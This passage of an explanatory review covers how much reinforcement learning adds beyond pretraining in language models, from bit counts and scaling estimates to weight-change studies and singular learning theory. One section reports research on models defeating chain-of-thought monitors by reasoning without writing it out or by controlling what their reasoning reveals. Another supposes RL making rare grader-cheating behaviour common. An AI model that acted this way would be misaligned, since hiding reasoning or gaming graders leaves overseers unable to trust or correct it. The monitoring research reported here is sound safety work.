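bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 when p is 25%, as in the 17 × 24 example, and 0.08 when p is 1% or 99%. The result of a task that the model nearly always passes, or nearly always fails, is hardly news.

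The early version of DeepSeek's R1 generated about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, then has it generate 1 trillion tokens during RL, in trajectories of 10,000 tokens each. Pretraining supplies about 30 trillion bits. RL produces 100 million trajectories, each supplying at most one bit, for a total of at most 100 million bits. RL therefore uses a tenth as many tokens as pretraining but supplies at most about 1/300,000 as many bits. The gap is wider for agents, whose trajectories can be much longer. Ord guesses that o3 generated about a million tokens on each of the long engineering tasks set by METR, an independent evaluator. With trajectories of that length, a trillion tokens of RL would supply at most a million bits.

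Ord acknowledges that both figures are upper limits. Some of the 3 bits per token is noise, because human writing is partly unpredictable. In reinforcement learning, developers can give partial credit instead of just a pass or fail, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

A bit from RL may also be more useful than a bit from pretraining. Ord's example is that much of the information in pretraining concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while success at a task is almost always relevant to that task. A single bit can also decide a lot. In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, one pass-or-fail result on the string ))(( would have distinguished nesting from counting. Similarly, ten bits are enough in principle to pick one of about a thousand policies, however complicated, provided the base model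 can already produce them all. Whether RL only selects among policies the base model can already produce or also creates new abilities is a separate dispute.

If only the number of bits mattered, RL would barely have worked, and the improvement from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, to o3 would have been too small to notice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), whose writer at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, calls RL's growing success "pretty mysterious" on that view.

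Ord's best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining supplies breadth. DeepMind used RL to train agents that played Atari games far better than people, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Reasoning models have likewise made their largest gains in mathematics and software, where developers chose to train them. If Ord is right, the bit count limits how much new information RL can add to a network, but it is a poor measure of how much that information affects the model's behaviour. A theory that covered 99.99% of the bits could still miss the ones that determine whether an agent heads for the coin or the right-hand wall.

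### Ord's estimate of how RL scales

Later that October, Ord estimated how much additional RL compute improves a model's performance. OpenAI's charts for o1 plot its AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute, the computation used to produce an answer. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The training curve for o3 fits this estimate, since a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%.

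To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching that step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. On these estimates, scaling RL added little to total training compute only while RL was a small part of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the period when RL could be scaled up with little effect on total compute was nearly over.

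Ord links this slow improvement to the shortage of bits, but the shortage alone can't explain it. If RL always got 10,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic compute axis would sit four orders of magnitude further to the right, with the same slope. The curve would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as it went on. That may well happen as developers move to longer tasks, because the bits per token keep falling, but this claim needs separate evidence.

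The slope comes from one company's charts and a single exam, and it also depends on the RL method. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to compare RL methods and found that some level off at higher scores than others. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

A deeper objection is that exam scores are the wrong basis for comparing pretraining and RL, even though both can raise them. Practice can teach an agent to use a particular tool or recover from its own mistakes, and there may be little text on the web that teaches these skills. A developer might therefore devote most of its compute to RL even if pretraining could raise exam scores with less compute. In that case, RL's share of compute reflects what only RL can teach and how much compute that takes, and the share could be very large even if RL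 supplies only a tiny number of bits.

Ord's forecast of slower progress also depended on pretraining having stalled. That was a reasonable reading of the public evidence in October 2025, but it was soon outdated.

### The return of pretraining gains

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how well its base models predict code held out from training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average pretraining loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A summary by the news site overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct next token of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

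The timing of the gains is more informative than their size. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss falls steeply. So the idea that progress had moved away from pretraining was roughly right about OpenAI for those years, but became out of date in 2026.

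The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI held out only a small amount of data, and Ord suspects that the way it measured the loss explains the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4, and that the chart may not correct for this. A new tokenizer can hide progress by raising the loss per token. If it cuts a text into 900 tokens where the old one made 1,000, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without such a plot, readers can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods or data.

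In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the post that accompanies the chart, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki makes the stronger claim that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also thinks another wave of pretraining advances could arrive as soon as 2027. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

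Open models allow a rough estimate of the division. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) measured how well the base models of 19 open reasoning models, released over 18 months, predicted text written after their training data ended. Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rate at fixed log-perplexity was about 52% of the overall rate, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar for perplexity on code and on web text, which partly answers a complaint that OpenAI's chart covers only code.

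Roughly half of the recent progress in open models came from something other than better prediction. RL is probably a large part of that half, but newer models also tend to have better supervised fine-tuning and to reason for longer when used. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for closed models. Even so, it is much higher than either of the simpler measures. RL used less than 4% as much compute as pretraining in R1-Zero, and it supplies a tiny fraction of the bits in any realistic training run.

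Safety researchers care more about whether a model deceives people or otherwise misbehaves than about its benchmark scores. One of their main tools is to look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that RL at the scale then in use did not meaningfully make models harder to monitor, even though RL rewards results and not honest explanations.

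OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues, tracks two abilities across the whole of training that could defeat a monitor. The first is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves the monitor nothing to read. This ability improved as the base model's perplexity fell and with some changes to the architecture. The second is controlling what the written reasoning reveals, which both RL and training on model-generated data can increase. Wang, Low and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

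draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models with lower base perplexity do better without written reasoning, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Successive models differ in more than perplexity, so a correlation between them can't prove that better prediction is the cause. If it is, however, a theory that dealt only with RL would miss the main source of an ability that safety researchers have good reason to fear. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down has to happen in its internal activity, which is also where computational mechanics looks for belief states.

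## Whether reinforcement learning builds new structure or selects from what pretraining built

Daniel Murfet was concerned that nobody could say how the circuits researchers find in a base model relate to the model's behaviour after further training with RL. In *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls raising this with Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic. Olah replied that fine-tuning probably recruits existing representations and circuits for a different purpose. Murfet finds this reasonable and says that Anthropic's comparisons of features before and after fine-tuning are consistent with it, but he doubts that such empirical checks can give the high level of assurance that safety researchers hope for.

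Much of the case for or against moving theory to RL depends on whether Olah's answer holds for RL. If RL only raises the probability of solutions that the base model already produces occasionally, it is selecting, and a theory of pretraining covers most of what is inside the finished model. If RL arrives at procedures that the base model doesn't have, it is building new structure, which a theory that stops at pretraining would miss. The distinction is blurred because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so a solution can be "absent" only in the sense that nobody would find it in a realistic number of attempts.

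Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a concrete example of Olah's answer in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step. They found a direction in the activity of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that makes its reasoning-trained version backtrack when added to that version's activity. Adding the same direction to the base model has no such effect, so the further training had given an existing direction a new use. But that training was distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's answers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that distilled and RL-trained models learn fundamentally different things, so the same claim about RL needs separate evidence.

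### Success over many attempts

The best-known evidence for selection comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after RL with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The paper measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

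A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is 92%. After RL, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other, so its pass@1 rises to 45% but its pass@128 falls to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own RL training, where average success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

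Pass@k can be misleading when answers are easy to guess. A model that guesses at random whether a string contains an odd number of ones will get almost every string right at least once in 16 attempts. If RL then taught it to count, pass@16 would barely change, even though the model had learned a new algorithm. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. Their programming results followed the same pattern, and a guessed program almost never passes all its tests.

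They also measured how predictable the RL-trained model's answers were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers. This test could miss what is new in an answer if it lies in a few unusual steps, because the measure used, perplexity, averages over all the tokens. If five tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a probability of 1% under the base model, they make the whole answer ten billion times less likely but raise its perplexity by only about 2%. The test also covered just two problems.

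*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) offers a different kind of evidence for selection, because it improves answers without changing the base model's weights. Its method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescales, which favours answers that were already likely. With a power of 4, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% would move to 84% and 16%. This nearly matched GRPO on tasks like those used in the RL training, and sometimes beat it on others. The method uses no reward, so the base model's probabilities must already have favoured many of the right answers.

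However, pass@256 can fall even when RL teaches the model to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh those gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made a non-trivial fraction of them solvable, but as training went on, losses on other problems increasingly offset this gain. When the researchers limited the updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found depends partly on which problems the model keeps training on.

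### How little the weights change

A second line of evidence for selection looks at the weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied 13 models and 10 training algorithms. For each weight matrix, they took the difference ΔW between its values after and before RL, and split it into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

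Each piece has rank 1, so it responds to a single direction in its input (v) and writes to a single direction in its output (u). The σ values are the sizes of the pieces, in descending order. The team kept only the largest piece from each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. The largest piece also grew almost linearly during training, so an early part of a run was enough to predict much of the rest.

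The 99.17% is a ratio of total accuracies, so it overstates how much of the improvement survives. If RL raised a model from 40% to 50%, the base model would already score 80% on this measure, and 99.17% would still correspond to about 96% of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation did not give this result, and their changes to the weights were ten to a hundred times larger.

Supervised training can also find effective rank-1 solutions when it is restricted to them. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable addition to a model whose own weights stay fixed, on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. The adapter was rank 1 in every matrix of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% when they trained all the weights.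 Across three benchmarks, it recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement from training all the weights. Cai and colleagues found that one piece per matrix is not enough for supervised training, but they cut down a finished change, whereas the adapter was restricted to rank 1 throughout training. RL tends to end up near a rank-1 solution without that restriction.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL also keeps a model's behaviour close to where it began. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. RL and supervised fine-tuning could both do well on the new task, but RL did far less damage to older abilities, even without a KL penalty. The explanation they propose is that RL learns from the model's own answers. With a pass-or-fail reward and some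 simplifying assumptions, they prove that it converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If every correct answer is available to the policy, that is simply the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed:

π(y) = π₀(y) / P₀(correct) for correct answers y, and 0 for the rest

Here π₀ is the base model and P₀(correct) is its chance of success. This is pure selection, and its KL divergence from the base model is −log P₀(correct), or 1.39 for a problem the base model solves 25% of the time. The proof assumes a convex set of possible policies, which neural networks generally don't have.

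It is less certain how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting, but in its experiments the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 13 points during GRPO training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into separate features. Only about ten features changed much, and those that grew stronger mostly marked things like arithmetic symbols and the start of a new step. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Adding the strengthened features to the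 base model by hand raised that share to 19.2%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so a large part of the apparent improvement came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read. A further 2,000 steps of RL did improve the reasoning itself, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a related model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

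### Why a small change can still be a new computation

It is tempting to conclude that RL can't have built anything if it changed so little. A tiny network shows why this doesn't follow. It has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons of the ReLU type:

output = ReLU(a + b) − w · ReLU(a + b − 1)

The second neuron is active only when both inputs are 1. With w = 1, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1 (logical OR). With w = 2, the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1 (exclusive OR). Changing this one weight is a rank-1 change, and it produces a different algorithm. The original network would never output 0 when both inputs are 1, no matter how many times it ran.

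Both neurons still do what they did before, so Olah's description fits this case. Recruiting old parts can also build a new algorithm. A researcher who had catalogued the neurons would still be right about each one, but would be wrong about what the network now does when both inputs are 1.

Real networks leave far more room for this. If a model has 224 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-1 change to each one involves about 1.8 million numbers. The changes also interact, since a change in an early layer alters what every later layer receives. Nor does a low-rank change imply that a model has learned nothing from outside. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, and concluded that it had picked up new reasoning patterns from its teacher. Ward, Riechers and Shai captured most of the benefit of similar training with a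 rank-1 adapter. The two studies used different models and amounts of data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it counts against treating low rank as a sign of selection.

The size of the weight change is no better a guide. In the image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variance in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also checked an earlier claim that RL leaves most weights untouched, and traced it to bfloat16, a number format that rounds very small updates to zero. Training with a more precise format gave the same performance and left no weights untouched. The changes also had full rank, which is compatible with the findings of Cai and colleagues because a full-rank matrix can still be dominated by one component.

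The parts that Cai and colleagues discarded may also matter for safety. Their tests measured whether the reduced models could still reason, but benchmark scores can't show whether the discarded parts affected, say, honesty. Existing tools may not detect small additions either. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model can miss what an adapter contributes. At every rank tested, the adapter's directions were about 74 degrees from the base model's, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap.

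### Procedures that the base model lacked

To show that RL builds new structure, researchers need to know what the base model had already learned, which is nearly impossible when it was trained on trillions of tokens of web text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, therefore pretrained a small transformer on an artificial language with known rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". Each step in the pretraining data applied one rule. In the RL task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for the final result. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

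The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. For the first 5,000 or so training iterations, it mainly got better at applying single rules. Then valid shortcuts began to spread, and by about iteration 12,500 they had become more common than single steps. A short run would have ended before the shortcuts spread. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had received 832 steps of RL. Steps in such different set-ups aren't directly comparable, but a study of brief training could plausibly find only selection.

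The researchers also tried training the model to imitate its own successful answers. The model improved faster at first, then levelled off while still taking many invalid shortcuts, because imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including the mistakes. GRPO also trains on the failed answers, so it makes a bad step less likely if that step is more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

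The token limit may have created the gap, since the base model might have solved more problems with more room to write. The shortcuts were still new, but in a language of fixed strings the model could have memorised them one by one. Abdulsalam and colleagues addressed the memorisation concern with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which they taught to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time before starting RL. They tested it on four levels of circuits too long for that method, with 40 circuits at each level. The RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while its starting point rarely solved any with 1,024. All these successes used a valid shortcut, and the variable names changed each time, so memorised strings would not have helped. The model also applied one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never shown or required it.

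Evidence from prolonged RL on ordinary reasoning tasks is harder to interpret. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a study which argues that long training lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains from long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on mathematics. But that model had already been distilled from DeepSeek R1, and gains in average performance can't show whether RL built new structure or selected from what the model already had.

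### How pretraining limits what RL can reach

Even in the clearest case of RL building new structure, the shortcuts it built depended heavily on habits learned in pretraining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained on data in which simplifying steps rarely followed one another, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. Making such steps more common overall helped only if they also came in sequences.

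*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence in chess, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The researchers pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles, starting RL from different points in pretraining. RL substantially improved every model when it had one attempt per puzzle. When the models had sixteen attempts, RL helped the smallest one but left the larger ones nearly unchanged or slightly worse, and extra pretraining often helped more than extra RL.

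This looks like Yue and colleagues' result, but in chess the researchers could also see how the probability of each legal move changed. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These effects partly cancel out, which helps explain the flat results for sixteen attempts. A move with a probability just under 5% would turn up at least once in 56% of sets of sixteen attempts, so RL may have selected many of these correct moves from the model's rare behaviour. The changes don't amount to uniform sharpening, however, because when Shen and colleagues tested whether RL had raised all the probabilities to some power, as in *Reasoning with Sampling*, the fit was only moderate.

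The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL. A billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on mathematics.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how early RL can start by applying it at several points during the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18% in the best of four runs, though some runs at that stage brought no improvement. The instability went away after about 10 billion tokens. On the harder MATH benchmark, RL alone never caught up with training that included worked solutions.

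The order of training also affected whether RL looked like selection. RL applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suggest that a model already trained on correct solutions to the same questions has less left to discover. If so, a study that starts with a fine-tuned model may underestimate what RL can add.

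Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether RL builds new structure or selects from existing structure depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, RL can make that solution more frequent. If it has all the separate skills but almost never combines them, it may learn to combine them through RL. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, RL failed when a model had every skill but never happened to produce a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations fixed this.

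### What the evidence supports at current scales

Researchers have most closely studied short RL runs on mathematics and programming, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In those runs, most of the measured gain comes from selecting among abilities that pretraining had already built. Longer training on tasks that reward combining steps can also build new procedures. None of these studies shows RL creating an ability from nothing, and in the controlled experiments the models had learned the component skills during pretraining. Pretraining theory would therefore remain necessary even if RL built many new procedures.

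It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models, which are larger and receive far more RL, often as agents. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Since the new procedures in the artificial language appeared late in training, more RL seems more likely to shift the balance toward building new structure than toward selecting from existing structure.

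It can also be hard to predict from the base model what RL will select. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that separate RL runs from the same base model tend to fix the same problems, so the outcome is partly predictable. But measures of how close the base model already was to a solution accounted for less than half of that predictable part. Selection can also make very rare behaviour common. Suppose a base model does something in one answer out of 10,000, and the reward is one point higher when it does. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective does it 69% of the time. A researcher who had studied a thousand of the base model's answers would probably never have seen the behaviour, which could be a way of cheating the grader.

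## Singular learning theory applied to reinforcement learning

A base model contains many solutions that RL might select or build on, and safety researchers would like to know in advance which one a training run will settle on. For prediction, according to SLT, training settles in the region with the lowest free energy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Chris Elliott and four colleagues at Timaeus and the University of Oxford, extends this result to RL. The team released the paper in January 2026 and last revised it in November. It proves a free energy formula for RL and reports an experiment on a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese.

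### Turning reward into probability

The first step replaces the loss with the regret. If R(w) is the expected return of the policy with parameters w, and R_max is the best expected return available, then

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

The return is the total reward of a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less. In the mouse's world, reaching the cheese after T steps earns γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.98, a mouse that starts four steps from the cheese can earn at most 0.98³ = 0.94. If it takes eight steps, it earns 0.87, so the regret of that trajectory is 0.07. If it never arrives, the regret is 0.94.

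A Bayesian theory needs a likelihood. The team gets one from the Kalman–Todorov duality, a rule from control theory that makes probability proportional to exp(−cost). With regret as the cost, the eight-step trajectory has a weight of e^(−0.07) = 0.93, and the failure has a weight of e^(−0.94) = 0.39. The weights of independent trajectories multiply, so n trajectories with an average regret of G_n have a combined weight of exp(−nG_n). The corresponding term in prediction is exp(−nL).

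Unlike log-loss, reward has no fixed units. A developer can multiply every reward by ten without changing which policy is best. In exp(−nG_n), this has the same effect as collecting ten times as many trajectories. The learning coefficient stays the same, but any prediction of when learning will switch from one policy to another depends on the developer's choice of reward scale.

The next problem is that the agent keeps changing, so its trajectories come from many different policies. To judge a candidate policy w by a trajectory τ that an earlier policy produced, the team multiplies the trajectory's regret, g(τ), by an importance weight:

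G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under policy w, and wᵢ is the policy that produced it. Suppose the earlier policy had a 50% chance of making each of two moves, and the candidate has an 80% chance. The candidate is then 2.56 times as likely to take this trajectory, so a regret of 0.10 counts as 0.26. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, as they do in the policy gradient. On average, the estimate equals the true regret.

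Multiplying the likelihood by a prior φ(w) gives a generalised posterior over policies:

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w)

The gradient of G_n is the update that REINFORCE makes when it learns from another policy's trajectories, so the posterior and the training algorithm share an objective. The policies that training finds may still differ from those with high posterior probability, and the relationship between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is as unresolved in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

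### The free energy formula for regret

The main theorem says that the free energy around a local minimum w₀ of the regret is, to leading order,

F = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n

The learning coefficient λ now comes from the geometry of the regret. The trade-off from pretraining carries over, so a simple policy with high regret can dominate until there is enough data to favour a complex one with low regret.

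The theorem holds only if no trajectory the agent could produce earns more than the best expected return from its starting point, which rules out lucky outcomes. For example, if the cheese is behind a door that opens half the time and reaching it earns a reward of 1, the best expected return is 0.5. A mouse that gets through then has a regret of −0.5, and one that doesn't has a regret of 0.5. These average to zero for the optimal policy, but any finite sample is noisy, and the noise can be larger than the small differences in regret that λ depends on. When the condition holds, an optimal policy has zero regret with probability one, and the noise shrinks to zero as a policy approaches the optimum.

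A deterministic environment meets this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. A language model answering a mathematics question is in such an environment, because only the model adds tokens to the text and the checker always gives the same answer the same reward. An agent that negotiates with customers is not in a deterministic environment, so the theorem fits the RLVR of 2025 better than the agentic training that developers are moving towards.

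For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem needs a further condition on the noise, which has to be verified case by case. These policies interest safety researchers most because training may stop at one of them. The theorem also requires smooth (analytic) neurons, which rules out the ReLU neurons in the mouse's network. Finally, it assumes that some setting of the parameters is exactly optimal. A network with the usual softmax output never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so it can approach the ideal mouse but never match it. These last two points may be technicalities, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover the network in the team's own experiment.

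### When a better policy takes over

Setting two free energies equal gives the amount of data at which the posterior switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one:

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

where δλ is the difference in learning coefficient and δG the difference in regret. The mouse's first two stable policies had average LLC estimates of 28.42 and 126.17, so δλ is about 98. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the second policy's regret is lower by 0.1. Then n*/log n* is about 978, and n* is about 8,900 trajectories. Below that number the posterior prefers the simple policy, although it is worse. If the gap were only 0.01, the switch would come at about 114,000 trajectories.

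The team therefore predicts that in ordinary RL with gradient descent, regret will plateau and then drop suddenly, and the LLC will rise at each drop. Others had already seen plateaus and sudden drops in RL, so the prediction about the LLC is more distinctive.

### The mouse and the cheese

The mouse moves in a 13-by-13 grid with walls around the edge, leaving 11 by 11 free cells. The mouse starts in one free cell and the cheese is in another, which gives 14,520 possible arrangements, few enough for the team to calculate the exact regret of any policy. A network with 15 convolutional layers takes the whole grid as input and outputs a probability for each of four moves. The team trained it from random weights using plain REINFORCE, without a baseline.

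The cheese was in a random cell in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. An agent that only sees cheese in the corner learns to go to the corner, like the agent in the coin game that learned to move right. The team trained 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve combinations of α and γ to see how agents learn to stop always going to the corner when this fails in some episodes.

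Most runs went through three phases. For the LLC estimates, the team trained 25 agents with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, because runs with those settings most often showed all three phases. The regrets below are calculated from the rule for an ideal policy of each kind.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Regret | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 0.51 | 28.42 | 5.65 |
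| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, and takes the cheese if it can do so on the way | 0.37 | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 0 | 328.69 | 85.21 |

The LLC rose rapidly at each transition while the regret fell, a pattern the team calls opposing staircases. The norm of the weights (their overall size) only grew steadily, so the LLC reflected something that the norm did not. The LLC also fell gradually during phase 3, when the policy was hardly changing, which suggests that gradient descent then found simpler ways to represent the same behaviour.

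In another test, the team estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2 and 3 both perform perfectly there, so regret is the same for both. The LLC curve often still showed the transition, although these estimates were much noisier. This is the paper's most interesting result for safety, because it hints that a measurement on familiar situations could reveal a change in how an agent would behave in unfamiliar ones.

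### How far the formula explains the phases

The LLC estimates are less local than the name suggests. They used nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 328.69 for a phase 3 agent means that regret was on average 0.33 higher at the sampled parameters than at the agent's own. That increase is nearly as large as the regret of a phase 2 policy. Unlike log-loss, regret also has a ceiling, since a mouse can't do worse than never finding the cheese. Regret can therefore rise further from a good policy than from a bad one, which could by itself produce higher estimates in later phases.

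However, the ceiling can't explain all of the stepwise increase, because the average rise also grew as a share of the return that the agent could lose, from about 8% in phase 1 to 26% in phase 2 and 38% in phase 3. The team also rejected the hypothesis that the LLC is just a linear function of the regret (p = 0.00014).

The n in the formula is clearly not the number of trajectories an agent has seen, because that reading gets the timing of the switch from phase 1 to phase 2 wrong. With the actual regret gap of about 0.14 between the two phases, the formula would predict a switch after roughly 6,100 trajectories. A single gradient step in the experiment used 9,600 grids in parallel, so phase 1 should have ended within the first step. In the team's fit to its own runs, agents leave phase 1 after about 990 steps, or some 9.5 million trajectories. The team claims only that the qualitative predictions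 hold.

The effect of α is also in the wrong direction. In the paper's fit, each increase of 0.1 in α delays the switch from phase 1 to phase 2 by about 69 steps. It should bring the switch forward, because a higher α makes phase 1 worse relative to phase 2.

The formula is better at predicting which runs skip a phase. With α at 0.6 or 0.7 and γ = 0.99, every agent went directly from phase 1 to phase 3, and with α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98 some did. The posterior should skip phase 2 if the regret drops much more from phase 2 to phase 3 than from phase 1 to phase 2, because phase 3 then overtakes phase 1 before phase 2 does. The formula ranks the settings correctly, since the second drop is about 3.0 and 3.1 times the first at the two settings where every agent skipped phase 2, 2.9 times where some did, and less at the other nine.

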